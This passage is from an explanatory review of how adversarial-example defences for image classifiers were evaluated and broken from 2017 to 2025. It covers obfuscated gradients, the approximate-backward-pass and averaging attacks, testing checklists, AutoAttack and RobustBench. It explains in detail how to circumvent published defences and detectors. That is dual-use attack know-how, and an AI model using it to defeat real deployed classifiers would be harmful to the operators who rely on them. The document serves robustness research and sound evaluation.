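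For detectors that were separate from the classifier, they wrote a new loss that was low only when the classifier was wrong and the detector accepted the image. One detector switches off random parts of the network, runs the image through it repeatedly and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the images from their first attack. They traced this failure to a badly scaled loss, replaced it with an average over several fixed random settings, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the defence survived an adaptive attack.

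This random detector was the most resistant of the ten, and Carlini and Wagner call it the only one they did not completely break. On CIFAR-10, attackers had to change images about five times as much to evade it, though people still could not see the changes.

Several detectors succeeded because of peculiarities of MNIST. One expressed each image as a weighted mixture of standard patterns, ordered from most to least variation among real images, and found that the last patterns had unusual weights in adversarial digits. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a blank square, so their border pixels are almost always zero, and the last patterns consist mostly of those pixels. The detector was detecting changes to the blank border, much as a detector trained on DARPA's data could rely on the simulation's time-to-live values. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, adversarial and natural images did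 not differ on this measure. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by keeping the weights of the last patterns unchanged.

Another detector compared the network's internal response to an image with its responses to training images of the same class. On MNIST, an informed attacker had to increase the average change to an image from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time, so rejecting untypical images could not work. Grosse's method and a similar one also failed to carry over to CIFAR-10, where they caught 70% of attacks only at a false-alarm rate of 40%.

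Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. Mistakes in rebuilding could make a detector look weaker than the original, but they are unlikely to explain the failures, because in several cases the rebuilt detector first matched the original's success against weak attacks.

### How training can hide the gradient

Distillation made gradients vanish through a numerical artefact. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network can also learn to mask its gradients. A network trained on one-step adversarial images can reach a low training loss equally well by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface so sharply curved around each image that the one-step attack moves in a useless direction.

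They examined an ImageNet network that other researchers had trained on one-step images, and used the same budget for each attack. Its error rates, as *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports them, were:

- 26.6% under a one-step attack with the network's own gradient;
- 36.3% under one-step images transferred from an undefended network;
- 58.3% after two gradient steps;
- 64.8% after a small random step followed by one gradient step.

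A white-box attacker can also use the transferred images, so a white-box attack that does worse than a transferred one is not working properly. The last two figures show that the network's own gradient was a worse first step than a random direction.

The defended network had also made the attack weaker. An undefended network misclassified 69.6% of one-step adversarial images made using its own gradient, but only 36.4% of those made using the defended network's gradient.

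Tramèr and colleagues proposed generating some of the adversarial training images on other, fixed networks, because the network in training cannot influence how strong those images are. In their larger model, this cut the error under the worst of 20 transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. They claimed robustness only to transferred attacks. The model won the first round of a 2017 competition with a score of 95.3%, but in a note added in April 2020, they reported that a newer transferred attack reduced its accuracy to 22%.

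The competition scored defences by their average accuracy over all submitted attacks, which hid weaknesses to particular attacks. The final winner averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy was as low as 11.8% on some attacks.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

By 2018 most researchers tested against iterative attacks such as PGD, and several new defences appeared to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks but gave no mathematical proof of it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly under each paper's own threat model.

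"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) uses "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from the way a defence is built, and distinguishes three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or because the calculation is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients arise when a defence is randomised, so that the attacker calculates a gradient for one random version of the network but the next image goes through a different version. Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in a row, because the gradient is then a product of many factors. The product of a hundred factors of 0.5 is about 10⁻³⁰, and that of a hundred factors of 1.5 is about 4 × 10¹⁷.

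Rounding can stop an attack. Suppose a classifier labels a number positive if it exceeds 0.5, and a defence first rounds the number to one decimal place. The input 0.56 becomes 0.6, which is positive. An attacker who wants a negative label may change the input by up to 0.12, and needs the slope of the score, here the rounded value minus 0.5. But 0.559 and 0.561 also round to 0.6, so the slope is zero and the attack does not change the input.

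The attacker can keep the rounding when calculating the answer but assume that rounding leaves the input unchanged when calculating the slope. The slope is then 1, so the attacker knows that lowering the input lowers the score. A step of 0.12 takes the input from 0.56 to 0.44, which rounds to 0.4, and the answer flips to negative. The defence had not removed the inputs that fool the classifier, since every value from 0.44 to just under 0.55 would have worked.

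Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation. Many defences have the form f(g(x)), where g cleans the image and f classifies it. Since a cleaned image resembles the original, g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat g as the identity:

∇ₓf(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

If g does something more complicated, the attacker replaces it with a smooth function that behaves similarly, but only on the backward pass. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack needs more steps. Using the smooth function on the forward pass as well made the attack useless or far less effective, because it then targeted a different model.

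The remedy for random defences is to average. If the defence applies a random transformation t to each image, the attacker aims at the average result over all transformations, whose gradient is the average of the individual gradients:

∇ₓE[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓf(t(x))].

At each step, the attacker draws several random transformations and averages their gradients. One defence randomly switches off neurons, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Ten draws per step were enough to cut its accuracy to 0%.

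Another defence resized each image at random and placed it at a random position on a larger blank square, with 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Its designers had tested it against an attack that used a small fixed set of combinations, and dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew a fresh sample of combinations at each step of their attack rather than trying them all. They reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

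| Defence | Data | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy when re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding an image from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
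| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 30% accuracy under attack, but adversarial training alone kept 47%. The designers had trained the combined version against their own weaker attack, and the network had not learned to resist a stronger one.

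PixelDefend uses a second network to move an image towards more typical pixel values before classification. Its designers had argued that an attack through the whole system was impractical because it would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish. The approximate backward pass avoided both problems.

Athalye and colleagues partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generator network can produce. They first found adversarial images among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would have left these images unchanged, but the actual defence's search for the closest image is imperfect, and it altered them enough to make the attack fail. They then attacked the defence using the approximate backward pass and succeeded 45% of the time.

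Like Nasr and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues do not count the extra computation an attack needs as robustness. They concede that the patch-based defence may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how it chooses patches.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
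- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images, although it could replace the image entirely.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack success rate.

Some of the original papers reported results that are impossible if the gradient attack is working properly. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial images transferred from another model. The Defense-GAN paper reported that an attack with an unlimited budget fooled its weakest model only 30% of the time.

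A defence that shows none of the signs on the list could still be masking its gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for ways to measure it without building a new attack for each defence. Later testing checklists include similar checks, but researchers do not always run them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two existing tests would have given strong evidence of masking in that defence. One was a plot of the loss around an image, which was full of spikes and local minima.

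### Why adversarial training with PGD survived

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training with PGD. They also could not lower the accuracy reported for a related method, but that was only 16%, even with a smaller perturbation limit.

Mądry and colleagues define training as a contest between two searches:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

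The inner search looks for the most damaging permitted change to each image. The outer search adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. In practice, PGD attacks the current network from a new random starting point, training updates the weights using the resulting images, and the cycle repeats.

One-step training has the same structure, but its inner search is so crude that a network can lower the loss by making the search fail. PGD is harder to defeat this way because it starts at random points and recalculates the gradient along the way. To check how thorough the inner search was, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. From these results, they conjectured that other attacks that use gradients were unlikely to find altered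 images with much higher losses, though they acknowledged that isolated ones could exist.

Their published results also show none of the warning signs. In their CIFAR-10 tests, attacks with more steps reduced accuracy more than attacks with fewer steps, and white-box attacks reduced it more than transferred ones. They released the code and invited others to attack the networks.

The number of steps may matter less than these results suggest. In their 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding by Wong and colleagues that one-step training can give comparable white-box robustness if it begins with a random step, uses a well-chosen step size and stops early.

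The CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. It classified fewer than half of the attacked images correctly. Small networks trained this way sometimes gave every image the same label. Athalye and colleagues add that training on changes that are capped at each pixel gives only limited protection against other kinds of change. In 2018 the method was also hard to apply to ImageNet, although Tramèr and colleagues report that others had managed it by 2020.

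## Rules for testing, and thirteen defences that failed despite adaptive tests, 2019 to 2020

In February 2019 Carlini and colleagues, including Athalye, Mądry, Papernot and Goodfellow, wrote that outsiders quickly refute most papers proposing defences. They thought much of the problem was that security testing is hard to do well, so they made a checklist from the errors they had seen. Every item would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations.

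### The 2019 checklist

The main checks, and the failures they catch, are:

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| State the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes | A claim that no experiment can contradict |
| Attack the whole system, from input to final answer | An attack that skips a cleaning step or a detector, and so targets the wrong model |
| Raise the perturbation budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing | An attack with a mistake in it, or one that masked gradients have stalled |
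| Double the number of steps | A search that stopped too early |
| Hold a randomised defence at one random setting | An attack that fails for some reason other than the randomness |
| Add attacks that do not use the model's gradient | Gradient masking |
| Remove the protective parts and attack what is left | An attack that fails because of a part nobody meant as protection |
| Try any new attack on a model known to be weak | An attack that would not work on any model |
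| Test with attacks that were not used in training | A network that has overfitted to one attack |
| Report accuracy on unaltered inputs | A defence that rejects or misclassifies too many ordinary inputs |
| Release the code and the tested model | Mistakes that the designers did not notice |

The budget check works because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. If a model keeps 40% accuracy with a budget of 4 and 45% with a budget of 8, the second attack must have missed changes that the first one found. The same applies to steps, since an attacker who runs 200 steps can keep the best result from the first 100. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they know of a case that needed a million. A sensible threat model can't limit attackers to 100 steps, because hardly any real attacker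 could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Having a defence's code matters partly because rebuilding the defence takes a long time. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested the nine ICLR defences in 2018, they spent five times longer re-implementing them than attacking them. Carlini and colleagues estimate that researchers publish only one paper re-testing earlier defences for every ten that propose new ones.

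They also reject tests against an attacker who does not know that the defence exists. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in their 2017 study of ten detectors to show that some failed even against this attacker. Later papers cited the study to justify testing only against an attacker of this kind. According to the 2019 guidance, Carlini and Wagner regret not having made their purpose clear.

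A designer who changes a defence after testing it has to attack it again. Athalye and colleagues compare the last such attack to a model's final test on data its developers have not used.

Carlini and colleagues warn against using the checklist to decide whether a defence works. A useless defence could satisfy every item, while adversarial training with PGD, one of the strongest defences then known, failed to satisfy them all.

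### How thirteen adaptive tests went wrong

By 2020 most designers of defences were trying to test adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry re-tested thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and broke or substantially weakened all of them.

The thirteen were a varied group:

- Four were detectors. One of these checked speech recordings, by comparing the transcript of a recording's first part with the start of the full transcript.
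- Three combined several networks or several outputs.
- Three processed the image before classifying it, for example by deleting random pixels and filling them in again.
- The other three changed the loss used in training, the arithmetic inside the network, or the type of classifier.

Tramèr and his co-authors chose the defences to illustrate different mistakes, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of how often published defences fail. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the sample also left out most variants of adversarial training.

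The first of four recurring mistakes was to attack only part of the defence. If a detector screens images for a classifier, an attacker has to fool both, and the detector may easily catch an image that fools only the classifier. The reported strength is then based on images that no informed attacker would send.

Some testers attacked the whole system but used an unsuitable loss. An attack needs a loss that rises as the model gets closer to a wrong answer. Suppose the correct class scores 10 and its nearest rival 8, and the attack tries only to lower the correct class's score. That score might fall to 6 while the rival's falls to 3. The loss has improved by 4, but the correct class now leads by 3 instead of 2. One of the thirteen defences trained its network with a new loss, and Tramèr and colleagues broke it by using a different loss in the attack.

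Other testers piled up complicated objectives. A detector may apply several checks, and the obvious adaptive attack adds a penalty for failing each one:

total loss = classifier term + c₁ · (first check) + c₂ · (second check) + …

The tester has to choose every weight c. If one is too large, the attack satisfies the corresponding check and neglects the rest, and if two terms push a pixel's value in opposite directions, the attack may stall. When such an attack fails, it is hard to tell which term caused the failure. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack that could work and adding to it only when an experiment shows the need. Against one detector, they replaced the separate penalties with the single goal of making the network's class scores for the altered image match its scores for an ordinary image of another class. An image with normal scores is likely to pass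 all the checks on those scores.

The fourth mistake was to reuse an earlier paper's attack. Designers tested their defences with the methods that had broken the defences of 2018, without adapting those methods. An attack that was adaptive against one defence is static when used unchanged against another.

### k-Winners-Take-All

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) tried to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated". Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, and an activation function decides which of them reach the next layer. The usual function, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. Xiao and colleagues instead kept only the k largest numbers in each layer and set the rest to zero. In their main version, k was a tenth of the numbers in the layer.

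This makes the network's output jump. Suppose a layer produces 5.00, 4.99 and 1.00, and k is 1. The next layer receives 5.00, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the second number to 5.01, the next layer instead receives 0, 5.01 and 0, and may respond entirely differently. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer, even small changes to the input almost always alter which numbers the layer keeps. The gradient gives only the slope between jumps, so it is of little use to an attacker.

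They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with four white-box attacks and a perturbation budget of about 8 on the 255-point scale. With ordinary training, accuracy under attack fell to 0% for a ReLU network and 13.1% for the new network. With adversarial training, the figures were 43.6% and 50.7%.

Xiao and colleagues knew about the work on obfuscated gradients, but thought the 2018 remedy, which replaces an awkward step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, would fail against their defence. They knew of no smooth approximation for their function, and argued that even if one existed, its errors would build up from layer to layer. They also checked one of the warning signs and found that white-box attacks did more damage than adversarial images transferred from other networks, as they should, even when the other network was a separately trained copy of the target.

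An attacker can also avoid approximating the function by using the network's scores to measure how the loss changes over a wider area. Suppose the loss falls by 1 for each unit that an input moves to the right, but also jumps up by 0.3 at every tenth of a unit. The loss then rises by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 over each tenth of a unit. The gradient is −1 almost everywhere, so an attacker who follows it moves left. An attacker who instead compares the loss half a unit to the left with the loss half a unit to the right finds that it rises by 2, and moves right.

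Tramèr and colleagues used this idea on whole images. In outline, the attacker adds many small random changes δᵢ to the image x, measures the loss L after each, and weights each change by how much it raised the loss:

estimated gradient ∝ Σᵢ [L(x + δᵢ) − L(x)] · δᵢ.

The jumps average out and the general trend remains. An ordinary iterative attack that followed this estimate cut accuracy from 13.1% to 0% for the normally trained network, and from about 50% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

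The second result is worse than leaving the defence out, because the ReLU network with adversarial training had kept 43.6%. This is probably because adversarial training depends on finding damaging images. Xiao and colleagues searched for them with eight steps of PGD, and the jumps disrupted PGD in training as well as in the test. As with thermometer encoding in 2018, the network learned to resist images from a weak attack.

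The 2019 checklist, published three months before the k-Winners-Take-All paper, calls for at least one attack that estimates the gradient from the model's scores or uses only its final label. Xiao and colleagues reported only one black-box test, which used transferred images. They also plotted the loss around an image and found a spiky surface, but they took the spikes to explain why the defence worked.

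### Mixup Inference

The second case is less dramatic, because the defence did include a sensible adaptive attack, at least on paper. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, blend each incoming image x with a random clean image xₛ before classifying it:

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)xₛ.

They repeat this 30 times with different clean images and average the 30 predictions. The method needs a network trained on blended images to give blended answers, so that a mixture of 60% truck and 40% bird scores about 0.6 for truck and 0.4 for bird. In the version they tested most, the clean images come from any class except the one the network first predicted. If that prediction was "truck" and λ is 0.6, truck gets about 0.6 in every run, while the remaining 0.4 averages out to about 0.04 for each of the nine other classes.

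Blending should weaken an attack in two ways. It multiplies the attacker's change by λ, so a shift of 8 in a pixel becomes 4.8. It also combines that change with a picture the attacker could not have predicted.

Pang and colleagues ran most of their tests against an attacker who did not know about the blending, and cited Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study for this setting. They also cited the 2019 guidance, which advised against testing this way. Their strongest network, which combined blending with adversarial training, kept 42.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without mixup inference and 63.3% with it.

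In the same table, Pang and colleagues report 57.9% for random resizing and 60.3% for a set of image transformations, each used in place of mixup inference. Adaptive attacks had reduced the original versions of both defences to 0% on ImageNet in 2018. In this static test, mixup inference therefore did only three to five percentage points better than methods already known to be weak.

Pang and colleagues based their adaptive test on the method Athalye's group had used against randomised defences, which averages the gradients at every step before changing the image. They adapt it correctly to blended images in their appendix, but in describing the experiment they say they averaged the finished changes instead. They did so because the attack clips pixels to the valid range, and the clipping differed from blend to blend.

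Averaging the finished changes wastes much of the attacker's budget. Suppose that three blends are equally sensitive to one pixel, and that the best change is +8 for two of them and −8 for the third. The average is (8 + 8 − 8) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.7, a third of what the attacker may use. If the attacker averages the gradients instead, the average points towards +8 at each step, and the pixel moves all the way there. Averaging the finished changes may also produce a change that fools none of the blends, because the attacker doesn't test it during the search.

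The original adaptive attack left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over the blends at every step and reduced this to 43.9%.

| CIFAR-10 network | Lowest accuracy its designers reported | Re-tested | Same training without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarial training | 50.7% | 0.16% | 43.6% |
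| Mixup inference, adversarial training on blended images | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

The figures in the last column come from the designers' own attacks, so they are upper bounds too. The benefit of mixup inference shrank from about 21 points in the static test to just over one. Nearly all the remaining robustness came from adversarial training.

### An adaptive attack must never do worse than a static one

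An attacker who knows how a defence works can still run a static attack, so the best adaptive attack must succeed at least as often as any static attack under the same threat model. If a static attack reduces accuracy to 50% and an adaptive attack reduces it only to 60%, the adaptive attack is faulty, and the defence's robust accuracy is at most 50%. Tramèr and colleagues treat such a result as a warning sign.

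Carlini and colleagues want testers to apply this rule image by image, because an adaptive attack may do better on average but still miss images that the static one breaks. Whatever those images have in common may help the tester find the fault.

The rule catches only some bad tests, because an adaptive attack can be stronger than the static one and still much weaker than the best available. Mixup inference passed because its designers' adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 57%, compared with 63.3% under their static attack, but 57% was still 13 points too high.

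### How much depends on the tester

A failed adaptive attack may mean only that the tester lacked skill or patience. The two cases above support this objection, because competent researchers who knew the earlier attacks still overestimated their defences. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the result depends on the tester's skill, and conclude that no automatic procedure can replace a tester who understands the defence.

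*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* appeared at NeurIPS in 2020, but not all of its reviewers were convinced. One asked how many of the thirteen defences needed a specially designed attack, since tuning the settings of PGD was enough to break many of them. Another asked why black-box attacks that query the model could not break them all. Part of the answer is that AutoAttack, an automated suite by Croce and Hein, reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All only to 19%, while the tailored attack reduced it to zero. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program meant to automate part of the design of such attacks by searching through combinations of parts from earlier ones. On 10 of 24 defences it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or better.

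The same reviewer also complained that the paper used existing techniques to break the defences. This is a fair criticism of the paper's originality, but because the techniques already existed, the defences' designers could have run the same attacks before publishing.

Skill matters less when an attack succeeds, because anyone can check the altered images, but someone does have to check them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* warns that adaptive attacks can contain bugs too, and describes an attack that ran in stages and could change a pixel by the full limit of 8 at each stage, or by 24 after three. Such a bug makes a defence look weaker than it is, and a tester can catch it by measuring the distance between each altered image and its original.

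Another objection is that designers have little reason to break their own work. One NeurIPS reviewer expected them to go on neglecting strong attacks, whether intentionally or not. Carlini and colleagues put more weight on self-deception. When an attack fails because of a coding mistake, the designer gets the result they hoped for and is less likely to look for the mistake. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to try as hard as they can, once the defence is finished, to show that it fails. Readers probably can't check whether anyone has done this. Re-tests by outsiders are a better safeguard, and released code makes them easier. Outsiders have the opposite incentive, since breaking a defence makes a better paper than failing to break it. Tramèr and his co-authors reduced the risk of bias by publishing their code and discussing their attacks with the original designers.

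Results are also hard to compare when every defence faces a different attack. The 43.9% for mixup inference and the 0.16% for k-Winners-Take-All are upper bounds from different attacks, and a better attack might lower the first figure further. A fixed suite such as AutoAttack tests every defence the same way, but it is not adapted to defences designed after it. Reporting both kinds of result gives readers a rough ranking from the suite and a check on each defence's place in it from the adaptive attack.

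Comparing defences also requires a common threat model. One NeurIPS reviewer, a security researcher, objected that the paper did not state precisely what each attacker could access, and that "white-box" alone was too vague. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examined whether defences that fail against a white-box attacker might still withstand a weaker one. It tested nine defences against an adaptive attacker of varying strength, without access to the model's gradients.

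The reviews were mixed at first, and NeurIPS's meta-review (2020) mentions concerns about how the thirteen defences were chosen. The conference accepted the paper after its authors replied.

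## Standard attack suites, leaderboards and checks on the attack itself, 2020 to 2025

Few designers of defences have the skill or time to invent a new attack for each defence. In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that runs on an image classifier without tuning. They had found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 checklist could test a defence badly, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that works without new settings for every defence.

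### How AutoAttack chooses its own settings

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size chosen by the tester. Croce and Hein found that the loss then levels off after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, and that such a small step size does no better in the end. The number of steps is therefore a poor indicator of an attack's strength.

Their version, Auto-PGD, begins with large steps that explore the whole permitted range and shortens them as it goes. The tester chooses only the number of steps. The first step size is twice the perturbation budget, enough to carry a pixel from one edge of its range to the other. In a run of 100 steps, the program checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

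- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last check, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the most damaging image found so far. With a budget of 8, for example, the first step size is 16. If only 16 of the first 22 steps (73%) raise the loss, the program cuts the step size to 8 and returns to the most damaging image.

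Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the standard loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the models where it did worse had masked gradients, and an extreme fixed step size happened to work well against them.

The standard loss, cross-entropy, has a weakness of its own. Its gradient vanishes when a network's scores are very large, which is how defensive distillation had stopped early attacks. Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, which divides one difference between scores by another:

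loss = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score).

If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Scores of 1,000, 800 and 500 also give −0.4, so scaling up a network's scores can't weaken this attack. The loss turns positive once a wrong class has the highest score.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each loss and adds two older attacks that use different search methods. Croce and Hein tested it on 49 models that always give the same answer to the same image.

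| Attack | How it searches | Models on which it beat the published result | Largest shortfall against the best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Raises the standard loss | 21 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, new loss | Aims at nine wrong classes in turn | 45 | under 12 points |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong classes | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Makes random changes and sees only the scores, for up to 5,000 queries | 17 | 70 points |

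The last column shows why a single attack is a poor test. One network kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% with the new loss. Square Attack, which uses no gradient, lowered accuracy below the published figures for all nine MNIST networks.

### What the re-test found

Under AutoAttack, 48 of the 49 models had lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. Most of the other models lost less than seven points. One CIFAR-10 network fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

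AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure for the one exception. That network's designers had run 200 steps of PGD from each of 180 starting points, or 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack's three gradient attacks take about 1,900 steps in total.

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences. In three, the attack averaged 20 gradients at every step. The other six used no averaging because the randomness had so little influence. All nine results were lower than reported, seven of them by more than ten points.

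Adversarial training with PGD had survived the re-tests of 2018. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack reduced its accuracy under attack from 47.04% to 44.04%. Several newer defences whose designers had claimed record robustness were much weaker than PGD training. AutoAttack used the same settings for every model and, on average, about as much computation as the designers had used, so the designers could have found these weaknesses themselves. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

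### RobustBench and its entry rules

Croce, Hein and colleagues then built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. *RobustBench* admits a model only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients are generally not zero.
- It always gives the same answer to the same input.
- It does not run an optimisation of its own for each input.

These rules exclude the kinds of defence that had produced misleading gradients in 2018. The organisers say that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test works well on all of them. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and promise to lift the rules if reliable standard tests appear.

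Later work on one excluded group, diffusion purification, supports their caution. This defence uses an image generator to add noise to each image and remove it again, in many random steps. Kassis and colleagues, cited in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing (Talluri, 2026), found that the defence's robustness collapsed once they calculated the gradients correctly and sampled enough random runs.

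The organisers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves. They also accept results from adaptive attacks, and beside AutoAttack's result they publish the lowest accuracy under attack that anyone has found, which is the best available upper bound on the model's robustness. They hope that outside attacks will stop designers from fitting defences to AutoAttack.

A flag marks models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. One sign of this is that Square Attack does better than the white-box attacks, as it did on a k-Winners-Take-All network. When the organisers ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, that network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

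In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, from Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), had 73.71% robust accuracy with a budget of 8 and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. For ImageNet, where the budget is only 4, the leading figure was 59.68% in a copy of the list held in February 2026 by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

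On the same CIFAR-10 list, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD scores 44.04%. Robust accuracy has therefore risen by almost 30 points since 2018. Every network on the list was tested with at least the same four attacks, so a weaker test can't explain the rise.

### Additions that fooled only AutoAttack

The leaderboard also records cases in which AutoAttack was wrong. In each row of this table, designers added a component to an existing robust network. The CIFAR-100 figures come from a RobustBench list for a similar dataset with 100 classes.

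| Component and dataset | Original network, best attack | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, on the leading network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

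Under the best attack, the network did slightly worse with the component than without it, although the component would appear to help in every case if judged by AutoAttack alone.

MeanSparse reduces small variations in a network's internal values around their averages. This disrupts the gradient much as rounding does, and Auto-PGD exposed the defence's weakness by using the approximate backward pass that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. The neural ODE block replaces ordinary layers with a differential equation that the computer solves for each image. Adversarial images made for the original network were enough to expose this defence's weakness.

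These results don't show that the designers set out to defeat AutoAttack, since a component that disrupts Auto-PGD by accident gets the same undeserved score as one built to disrupt it.

AutoAttack is much more accurate on networks without such components. For eleven adversarially trained networks on the CIFAR-10 list, the designers also ran an extra attack, which lowered AutoAttack's figure by only 0.01 to 0.13 points. The list shows no result below AutoAttack's for most other entries, but this may only mean that nobody has tried hard to find one.

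### Checks that look at the attack

To tell a strong defence from a broken attack, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, wrote a program that watches an attack as it runs and reports six signs of trouble:

- The gradient is zero, or calculating it produces an error.
- The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, among 100 random points very close to the image.
- The attack found an adversarial image along the way but returned a later image that does not fool the model.
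- The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps.
- The altered image fools the model the attacker worked on but not the defended one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails.

Each indicator suggests a way to repair the attack, such as averaging over random changes, running more steps or choosing another loss. Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 test images for each, and then repaired the attacks.

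| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Main fault in the attack | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | Gradients vanished | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | Loss too jagged to follow | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | Loss too jagged to follow | 0% |
| A varied group of networks | 48% | Only ten steps | 0% |
| A detector of adversarial images | 77% | Stalled on very small gradients | 1% |
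| JPEG compression | 74% | Aimed at the undefended network | 1% |
| A classifier with a "reject" class | 75% | Stopped early or got trapped in that class | 3% |

As a control, they ran PGD on an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. No indicator was triggered in either case, and accuracy under attack was 0% for the ordinary network and 48% for the adversarially trained one. After they repaired the attack on k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators were still active, which correctly indicated that a better attack could lower the defence's 9% accuracy further.

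The third indicator revealed a fault in the attack software. The versions of PGD in the four most widely used Python libraries returned the last image of the search, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In the original test of random image transformations, this fault discarded successful attacks on 33% of the images.

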